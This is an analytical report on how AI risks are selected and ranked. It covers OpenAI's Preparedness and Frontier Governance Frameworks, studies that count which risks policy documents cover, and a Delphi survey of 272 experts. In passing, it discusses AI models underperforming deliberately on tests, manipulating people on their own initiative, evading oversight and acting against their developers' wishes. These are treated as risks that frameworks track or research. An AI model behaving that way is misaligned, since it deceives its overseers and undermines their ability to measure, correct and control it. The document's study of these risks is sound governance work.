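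OpenAI created the Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet its criteria for tracking but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. They include nuclear weapons, even though OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development without classified information. Failing the criteria therefore explains why OpenAI does not track persuasion, but not why it left persuasion out of the Research Categories. To justify leaving it out, OpenAI would have to argue that even extreme persuasion could not contribute to severe harm, which is difficult to reconcile with what it wrote in 2023 about controlling nation-states.

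A better defence of the move than the one based on the criteria is that an influence operation needs many accounts and messages, which OpenAI can look for while customers use the model. A test before release shows that a model argues well, but so does a good teacher or a model that helps people stop smoking. Monitoring may show what someone is using the ability for. This defence works for ordinary political manipulation, but it is weaker for a model that manipulates people on its own initiative, or for a capability so strong that a few conversations with the right officials would be enough.

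Unlike the threshold, the rules that replaced it describe how a model should behave, and a model can fall short of them without triggering any decision about release. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

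### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties, mainly those under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's Code requires providers to assess. OpenAI's two frameworks differ in scope and in the size of harm they cover.

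| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Listed, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
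| Manipulation | Outside | Listed, with no tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Autonomy and evading oversight | Research | Part of loss of control, with tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory |

Regulators have therefore put manipulation back on one of OpenAI's lists. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks on that list, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It again argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but a provider that follows the Code has to decide whether each risk is acceptable. The AI Office could fairly ask how OpenAI decides this for manipulation without any risk levels to compare a model against.

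The lower bar for harm seems to have had less effect than one might expect. The upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons use almost the same words as the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI thus sets its main thresholds at the same capabilities whether the harm in question is 51 deaths or several thousand. This could be reasonable, since a model that can help with a small attack might often be able to help with a large one. It is less obviously reasonable for chemical weapons, because an attack that killed 60 people would take much less skill than one that killed 5,000.

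OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific regulations. So the governance framework is better evidence of what lawmakers want OpenAI to cover than of what the company considers most important. Neither document has a category for discrimination, loss of privacy or job loss.

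### Objections to the selection

A common worry is that the "measurable" criterion favours risks that are easy to test. OpenAI's own explanations partly support this. It moved autonomous replication to the Research Categories because it did not yet understand the danger well, and moved nuclear weapons there partly because they are difficult to study. The criterion could also prolong the neglect of some risks, because a risk that nobody has funded research on will lack good tests, and a company can then cite the lack of tests as a reason not to track it.

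OpenAI would presumably reply that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. It also promises to invest in better tests for its Research Categories, which partly addresses the problem that risks excluded for lack of tests might never get them. OpenAI still guards against some risks that fail the criterion. For example, it builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with nuclear weapons and tests whether the models refuse.

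However, the company already has ways of acting on poor measurements. If a model may be underperforming deliberately, the framework allows OpenAI to use a cautious upper estimate of its ability. In its governance framework, OpenAI says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It could do the same for autonomous replication by assuming that a model has the ability unless tests show otherwise. This could cause many false alarms. Without a good test, every strong model would need the full set of safeguards, which could be expensive and would take engineers away from dangers they understand better. But OpenAI could weigh these drawbacks openly for each risk instead of excluding a risk from the start because it is hard to measure.

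Another problem is that the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion can exclude harms that accumulate slowly, if people could in principle put them right. A slow harm can still qualify if it is irremediable. OpenAI included AI self-improvement on this basis, describing it as potentially irremediable.

The best argument for leaving slow harms out of a framework is that people can stop them partway through, which is also an argument for California's single-incident condition. But this holds only if the response comes in time. Suppose that people's growing dependence on AI companions costs a country $1 billion in the first month, and that the monthly cost grows by 10% each month. The total passes $200 billion in the 32nd month, and about half of it arrives in the last seven months. A government that waited two years for clear evidence, and then took another year to pass a law, would act after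 most of that damage had happened. A remedy can also become politically impossible by the time people agree they need it, for instance if millions of jobs depend on the product that causes the harm.

OpenAI could soften the criterion without having to track every social problem. It could ask whether anyone is likely to notice the harm and apply a remedy before the total harm becomes severe, instead of asking only whether a remedy is feasible. Job loss might still not qualify, since governments already publish employment figures every month. A slow loss of the ability to check what AI systems are doing would be more likely to qualify, because the people affected would be losing the means of noticing it.

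OpenAI's framework also covers very few risks. Of the twelve in NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, only CBRN weapons and information security clearly match a Tracked Category. A short list is not necessarily a fault. OpenAI says that its wider safety work deals with many harms below its severity bar, and a framework that could halt a release over any factual error would halt every release. The more serious issue is that the other policies have less force. A team working on bias may be large and competent, but the Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for bias at which OpenAI must delay a model.

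Even for the Tracked Categories, OpenAI's framework provides less protection than the word "must" suggests. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, judges whether they do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, overseen by a board committee. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the 2025 version for covering models that act against their developer's wishes during internal use, but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because it specifies no level of assurance for safeguards.

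OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable protection. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning resembles that behind the net-new criterion, in that OpenAI's restraint achieves less if criminals can get the same help from someone else. This point about marginal benefit is sound, but it makes the priority of a risk depend partly on the least careful company in the industry.

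### Rewriting the framework

In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for models with Critical capability, the most dangerous level in its framework. For all three Tracked Categories, its instruction for that level was to halt further development until it had done so. OpenAI had no such models at the time, and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

On 7 August 2026, before a new version of its framework had appeared, OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that most of it dated back to 2023. The basic idea of thresholds does date from then, but the criteria and the current categories are from 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety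 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the old document no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI put it more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying that it "will evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that extended beyond it.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's first Critical rating, described the safeguards that level required, and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 framework. It is arguable whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt. It paused some of its training, but it also wrote in August that some work on Astra already met its new security requirements. OpenAI could be said to have complied if requirements published in a blog post count as the missing standard, but not if the standard had to be in the framework itself and go through the same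 approval process as the rest.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. Early that month it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding software flaws, and still classified it as Critical under the framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is still organised around biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The April 2025 categories therefore remained in use three months after the company announced the rewrite.

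In practice, OpenAI's priorities had already changed. The August measures concentrate on whether models behave as their developers intend and whether staff can detect it when they don't. The 2025 framework places most of these problems in its Research Categories, such as undermining safeguards, but by November they determined whether a model could proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to release, and says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The Tracked Categories alone therefore understate how much weight OpenAI now gives to the risk that models won't behave as intended.

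OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that do not depend on particular risks. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reported that on 30 November the company called on leading developers to agree on levels of general capability, and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first condition would be that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Such thresholds would apply to any sufficiently capable model, even if nobody had listed the dangers it poses. But developers would still have to decide which safeguards to demonstrate, and they could not use a perplexity score to choose between working on the risks of cyberattacks and those of persuasion.

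## Studies that count which risks documents cover

OpenAI's frameworks have no category for discrimination, loss of privacy or job loss. To find out whether other companies, legislatures and agencies leave out the same risks, researchers have gone through dozens or hundreds of documents and recorded which risks each one covers.

A coverage study starts with a taxonomy, here a fixed list of risks to look for. The researchers choose a set of documents and write a coding rule for what a document must contain to count as covering a risk. Coders, who may be people or AI models, then apply the rule. The researchers check the coders' work, usually by having several of them code the same documents and measuring how often they agree.

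Whether a study counts a document as covering a risk can depend entirely on the study's coding rule. Suppose a law requires developers to "consider harms such as bias" and doesn't mention the subject again. The law covers discrimination if the rule is to count any mention, but not if the rule is to count only specific safeguards.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) combined existing lists of AI risks into a public database. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For example, the privacy and security domain has one subdomain for leaks of personal data and another for weaknesses in AI systems that attackers can exploit.

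The team found 17,288 articles, screened 7,945 of them with help from machine-learning software, and read 91 in full. They kept 43 and later added 31 that experts had recommended. They extracted the risks from each document and assigned 87% of these risks to a subdomain. The rest lacked detail or did not fit the team's definition of a risk.

The first version of MIT's AI risk database, released in 2024, contained more than 700 risks from 43 frameworks, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains then in use, and the most thorough mentioned 70%. In the 2026 version, the average framework covers eight of 24 subdomains (33%), and the most thorough covers 20 (83%). The average has hardly changed, although the number of documents has grown by more than 70%.

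A low percentage does not necessarily mean a framework is flawed. Many of the 74 documents deal only with language models or generative AI, so some risks fall outside their scope. The percentage also depends on how the MIT team divided AI risks into subdomains. A framework that covered eight subdomains scored 35% in 2024, and the same framework scored 33% after the team added a 24th subdomain.

Counting each subdomain once gives them all equal weight, which is a choice about priorities. The taxonomy has two subdomains for bias (unfair discrimination, and unequal performance across groups) but puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together in one. A framework that dealt only with bias could therefore score two out of 24, while one that dealt only with cyberattacks and biological weapons might score one. Similarly, if one list covered 12 subdomains that accounted for 10% of the expected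 harm from AI, and another covered three that accounted for 70%, the first would score 50% and the second 12.5%.

Slattery and colleagues could not avoid this by weighting the subdomains, because their database does not record how likely or severe each risk is. They call for other researchers to assess both. They also acknowledge that they did not have two people code every risk, and that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into the same subdomains. However, a few coding mistakes would not close the largest gaps. Risks in the domain of AI system safety appear in more than 75% of the frameworks, the welfare of AI systems in 3%, and risks from several AI agents interacting in 7%.

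### The MIT and CSET mapping of laws and policies

The repository mostly shows which risks researchers and other list-makers have written about. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues applied the same taxonomy to more than 950 documents to see which risks lawmakers and agencies cover. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI, kept by the research centre CSET. In April 2026, CSET announced an update that covers over 1,000 documents (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

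The team used a language model to code the documents. According to CSET, they chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. In a follow-up study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add that the comparison covered cost as well as agreement with the human reviewers, and that Claude performed best.

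Six documents are too few for a reliable test. If the model misjudged one document in ten for some subdomain, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six revealed the problem. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used a larger sample, comparing labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o with human labels for 300 reported harms, sorted into the seven MIT domains. GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. That is a good result, but it does not transfer to the MIT mapping, because sorting one harm into seven groups is much easier than deciding which of 24 risks a whole statute covers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping, says a systematic validation is still under way.

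In the current version, the model gives each document one of three scores for each subdomain. A score of 1 means the document never mentions the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and gives no specific measures, and 3 ("good coverage") means it describes clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. The scale originally had five points, and the team changed the model's instructions to make it less overconfident, according to a second-hand summary by learnbydoingwithsteven in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

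According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the subdomains covered by the most documents in the whole archive are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Those covered by the fewest are the welfare of AI systems, risks from interacting agents, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power and environmental harm.

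The figure for governance failure is unreliable. The subdomain covers regulation and oversight that fail to keep up with AI, but most AI policies discuss oversight and risk management without suggesting that either might fail. The model tends to count these policies as covering the risk. A note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* says the model's understanding of the category "is not correct enough" to conclude that governance failure is among the most covered subdomains. The coding rule now excludes documents that merely describe a governance structure, but the MIT Initiative still warns that the model over-counts coverage in documents that use governance language. Because the known errors of this kind are over-counts, the mapping's low figures are probably more reliable than its high ones.

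Most of the documents in the sample are in English and come from the US government, mainly at the federal level, so the totals are weak evidence of European or Chinese priorities. Each document counts once, whatever its importance, including a section of a flood-monitoring act that sets up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible topic.

Hung and colleagues avoided mixing countries by including only US federal documents. The 684 documents they kept had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table gives their counts for some of the 24 subdomains.

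| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive pressure among developers or states | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
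| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Welfare of AI systems | 0 | 0 | – |

The ranking of risks depends on the column used. Security has about twice as many mentions as transparency, but almost the same number of documents treat each in detail. Competitive pressure ranks fourth by mentions and ninth by good coverage. Toxic content ranks first in the last column, although only 38 documents mention it. The choice of column can therefore often support different claims about which risk Congress and federal agencies cared about most.

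### Why a mention is neither a priority nor a budget

Hung and colleagues say their counts measure "documentary attention" and that high coverage does not show that governance is effective. They compared the counts with the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud and manipulation, but only 20% of the federal documents that cover this risk also mention finance.

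The low count for finance may not reflect neglect, because AGORA usually leaves out laws that apply whether or not someone uses AI. Fraud against a bank is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses, and banks already face heavy regulation. Legislators may have written little about AI in finance because they thought existing law was enough. They could be wrong, since older rules may not cover a trading system whose decisions nobody can explain. The low count is a reason to check, but only reading the banking laws would show whether there is a gap.

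Hung and colleagues calculate a gap score for each sector by putting its expert rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the share of a risk's documents that mention the sector. A sector with the highest possible rating and a 20% share has a gap of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The ratings and shares have no common unit, and most sectors show a gap because documents rarely mention every sector. Hung and colleagues therefore advise using the scores only to compare sectors with one another.

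The counts include bills as well as laws. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the April 2026 update, 44% of the legally binding documents in the wider archive were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were proposals. A bill that nobody debated can therefore add as much to a risk's total as a law that agencies enforce. Some national security documents are secret, so the counts could also understate the attention that officials give to weapons and cyberattacks.

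A document can mention a risk to reduce the attention it gets. The White House's AI action plan mentions misinformation to recommend that NIST remove the subject from its guidance. The MIT rule might exclude this case because it requires a document to address the risk itself, but a cruder word count would add it to the total for misinformation.

Counting which risks documents cover is a poor guide to how much is spent on each. An agency might give fraud and biological weapons a page each in its strategy, then assign three people to one and 60 to the other. A count would give both risks the same score. It would also miss large spending that gets little text, such as a single sentence in a spending bill that pays for a large laboratory.

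Counting works better for finding omissions. Of 684 documents, only nine mention interacting agents and only one discusses them in detail. Someone who read them all without counting could not be confident of noticing this. An official who learns of the omission can ask whether another law covers the danger, whether it is too small to need one, or whether everyone assumed somebody else was responsible. Repeating a count with the same rule would also show whether attention to a risk was growing.

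### Franklin's scores for 21 instruments

Covi Franklin's forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (April 2026) scores 21 instruments against 29 risks in eight categories, using a coding rule that takes enforcement into account. The instruments include laws, voluntary guides, company frameworks and government declarations, such as the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. Franklin chose them for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to the most capable AI.

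The mean of all 609 scores is 0.64 out of 3. Franklin also combined the 29 risks into their eight categories and reported how the resulting 168 scores were distributed.

| Score | What the instrument contains | Share of category scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the risk | 58% |
| 1 | A mention, but nothing that requires or recommends action | 30% |
| 2 | Specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices | 10% |
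| 3 | Specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies | 2% |

Franklin concludes from these shares that in nearly nine in ten combinations of policy and risk, the policy either ignores the risk or mentions it without acting on it. That is probably too harsh, because averaging the scores for several risks hides strong provisions. For example, a law with enforceable rules on one of the four risks in a category, and nothing on the others, would score 3, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.75, which rounds to 1, the score for a law that merely mentions the category.

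Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework both score 2.3 on alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems do what people intend and whether people can stop them, while the EU AI Act scores 1.3. On security and conflict, both company documents again score 2.3, and the Act scores 0.5. The company documents score much lower on economic risks such as job losses, where Anthropic's scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scores 0.0, and on human and societal risks, where both score 0.3.

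The 2.3 averages conflict with Franklin's statement that no company framework scores 3 on any individual risk, because scores of 2 or lower cannot average 2.3. Either some of the companies' scores were 3, or the category averages are wrong. If the companies' averages were capped at 2, they would still be higher than the Act's in both categories, so the direction of the contrast could be right, but its size is doubtful.

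Scoring documents one at a time also misses how they work together. A score for the Act alone leaves out its Code of Practice, so it understates what the EU expects of the largest developers. Franklin treats company frameworks as voluntary by design, but California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation.

Across all 21 instruments, the category averages range from 1.04 for alignment and control to 0.30 for economic and systemic risks. Franklin explains this pattern by arguing that governance "follows institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude". Developers already have ways to test models and publish the results, so they and their regulators can write rules about that. Reducing the harm from job losses would take coordinated work by labour ministries, schools and welfare systems, and nobody has built the institutions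 for it. Franklin adds that the companies' strong areas coincide with their commercial interests, and that no company will write binding rules about its own market power.

This is plausible, and the MIT Initiative suggests something similar about its own results. But Franklin did not measure the size of any risk or the capability of any institution, and testing the claim would require independent estimates of both to see which better predicts coverage. Hung and colleagues' counts fit the claim only in part. American law against discrimination is decades old, so the institutions exist, yet only 87 of the 684 federal documents mention unfair discrimination by AI. Of the documents that mention it, 43% treat it in detail, roughly twice the rate for security weaknesses. Existing institutions may therefore make detailed rules easier to write without making a subject more politically attractive.

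Even if Franklin is right, it can sometimes make sense for governments to prioritise the risks they are already equipped to handle, since work on a smaller risk can have a higher marginal benefit. The criticism is stronger over the long run, because governments can build new institutions but are unlikely to do so for risks their documents never mention.

One person assigned all the scores, so there is no measure of how far a second reader would agree. This matters most when choosing between a 1 and a 2, because a recommendation might count as either a principle or a practice. Franklin published the scores with excerpts and reasons, so readers can challenge individual judgements. They can less easily guard against the effects of which documents were selected. Removing just the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks from the 21 documents would roughly halve alignment and control's lead over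 the next category, governance and institutional risks, from 0.19 to 0.09.

### SaferAI's scores for company frameworks

The company frameworks look much weaker when researchers compare them with practice in other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them for the organisation SaferAI on 65 criteria, most of which come from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Each framework received one of seven scores, from 0% to 100%, on each criterion. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

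The criteria fall into four groups, each worth 25% of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance. The group on identifying risks has three parts:

- Known risks: does the company cover cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and does it justify leaving any out?
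- Unknown risks: does it search for dangers that nobody has listed yet, for instance by letting testers probe a model without a fixed plan?
- Risk modelling: does it work out step by step how each harm could happen, and give priority to the most severe and probable cases?

Scores for identifying risks range from 7% (Cohere, Microsoft and Naver) to 32% (OpenAI), with a median of 16%. Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four areas of risk, and most don't explain why they chose them. No company scores above 10% on searching for unknown risks.

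OpenAI's overall score shows how the groups combine.

| Group of criteria | Weight | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 25% | 32% | 26% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 25% | 28% | 21% |
| Reducing risks | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| Governance | 25% | 35% | 49% |
| Overall | | 33% | 34% |

For OpenAI, (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4 = 33.25, which rounds to 33%. Anthropic ranks first of the 12 and OpenAI second, but that order depends on giving the four groups equal weight. If identifying risks counted for 40% and the other groups for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by 33.0 to 32.6. Large differences depend less on the weights. Cohere, in last place with 8%, scores no more than 12% in any group, so no choice of weights could bring it near the top.

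A score can also hide the most important distinction in a framework, which is whether a risk has thresholds that could stop a release. OpenAI gets 63% for its coverage of known risks, the highest of any company, partly because Stelling and colleagues credit it with splitting autonomy into "tracked subcategories" such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. In OpenAI's 2025 framework these are Research Categories, which have no such thresholds. Google DeepMind gets 43%, although it is the only company that covers all four of the suggested areas.

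Franklin gives Anthropic 2.3 out of 3 on alignment and control, or 77%, while Stelling and colleagues' SaferAI ratings give it 34% overall. The gap is probably mostly due to what each study looked for. Franklin looked for specific provisions, and Anthropic's policy has many. Stelling and colleagues looked for what a nuclear regulator might expect, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk and proof that safeguards keep the company below it. They call this benchmark aspirational, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

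Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, without testing whether they were any good or whether companies kept them. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report that its framework had led readers to expect. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

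One of the 65 criteria directly concerns ranking, namely whether a company gives priority to its most severe and probable risks. Cohere gets the highest score on it, 75%. The company says it assesses the likelihood and severity of potential harms, and it rates them in words from low to very high. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but does not seem to apply it to particular scenarios. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its models of how a catastrophe could happen. Cohere comes closest to ranking its risks openly but finishes last overall, because ranking counts for so little in the total.

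## Surveys that ask experts to rank AI risks

Researchers who want figures on the danger of each AI risk usually have to ask experts, because counting what documents cover can't measure this. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published what seems to be the most detailed comparison so far, in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 AI risks.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The first round was in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, the experts could read other people's reasons and see how the group's ratings were spread. 214 experts completed all three rounds. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons let experts discover when they disagreed only because they had read a question differently.

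### How the experts scored 24 risks

The risks are the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, from unfair discrimination to environmental harm. Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed by September 2030. Suppose an expert gives 10 points to level 1, 20 to level 2, 30 to level 3, 25 to level 4 and 15 to level 5. The expert's mean severity is then (10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 4 + 15 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.15, and their probability of a catastrophe (level 5) is 15%. The team then averaged the answers of all the experts who rated each risk.

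The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm, four of which are in this table.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A contained leak of basic data at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
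| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

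The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do, with no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

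To take part, people needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive research contributions. Of those who named their type of employer, the largest group worked at universities, while 12 people worked in government and nine at leading AI companies. The experts decided for themselves which risks they knew well enough to rate. Relevant knowledge of lack of transparency was claimed by 163 people, but only 34 claimed it for environmental harm. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks, so few can have been narrow specialists.

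### A near tie at the top

The five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual are as follows.

| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity | Probability of a catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or failure | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
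| Competitive dynamics | A race that leads companies or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to develop or use weapons, including malware | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | AI concentrating power and resources in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | AI inadvertently producing or spreading falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

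Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. False information would tie for first if each of its raters moved five percentage points of probability up one level of harm, for instance from "substantial" to "severe". Nobody can forecast the next five years that precisely, so the order within the top five is uncertain.

The intervals for the probability of a catastrophe also overlap, even those for dangerous capabilities and false information, but two figures can differ even when their intervals overlap. These two differ by 8.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6.6 points if the two sets of ratings are independent. The experts therefore probably consider a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities more likely than one from false information. The same rough calculation shows no clear differences among the other four risks. It accounts only for chance in which experts took part,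 not for whether they are right.

Ranking by the probability of a catastrophe would change which risks are in the top five. AI misalignment, meaning that systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want, is not in the top five by mean severity. But its probability of a catastrophe is about 17%, and that of governance failure is about 14%. False information would therefore come seventh at best. Its mean severity is presumably high because experts are confident that it will do a fair amount of harm, even if few expect it to cause a catastrophe.

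The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, this could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Competitive dynamics overlaps with nearly every other category. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, described it to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A government that split a budget equally among the five categories could pay for the same safeguard several times.

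The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe. Combining these figures as if the risks were independent would be a misuse, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability and expect catastrophes to be correlated. With exactly 10% for each of the 18, that calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The averages also don't show how widely the experts disagreed, which was most of all over how much probability to put on the worst level. An average of 20% could come from a panel that agreed on 20%, or from one split evenly between 2% and 38%.

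### How the order depends on the question

Experts thought that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but not equally.

| Risk | Catastrophe under business as usual | Catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations | Share of the probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
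| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for the large falls: experts may find these risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or high figures may have more room to fall. The last cannot explain why competitive dynamics, which starts lowest in the table, falls by the largest proportion. Another possible explanation is that the scenario treats part of the problem as already solved. A race does harm because companies and states skip precautions to stay ahead, but in the scenario they take the cost-effective ones. The drop to 7% is therefore weak evidence that anyone knows how to stop a race. It also doesn't show the marginal benefit of trying, since the survey doesn't specify a method or cost for any mitigation.

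Environmental harm ranks outside the top five risks under business as usual, but with mitigations, experts gave it a 12% probability of causing a catastrophe, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons. One expert argued that large models and data centres would continue to consume energy and strain resources. There were so few raters that one person who put all 100 points on catastrophe would contribute almost three of the 12 percentage points.

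The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from all 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of the panel), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%), the loss of a shared reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Competitive dynamics and false information dropped out of the top five. If the experts had each chosen three risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen any given risk, so they chose weapons and cyberattacks only about twice as often as chance would predict.

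Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may be more salient, or that the severity scale misses something people care about. The scale supports the second explanation, because its ten kinds of harm include property damage and toxic content but not emotional dependence or the loss of skills, which are much of what people fear from overreliance. A government that considered only the severity ranking would put overreliance near the bottom partly because the scale omits these harms.

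A company that ranked risks by its own exposure would put them in yet another order. Experts rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated providers of computing power and data as minimally vulnerable to most of them, with exceptions such as environmental harm and weak AI security. They gave the most responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers are moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and damaged reputations. The people with the most power to set priorities would therefore often suffer less than users and the public if those priorities were wrong.

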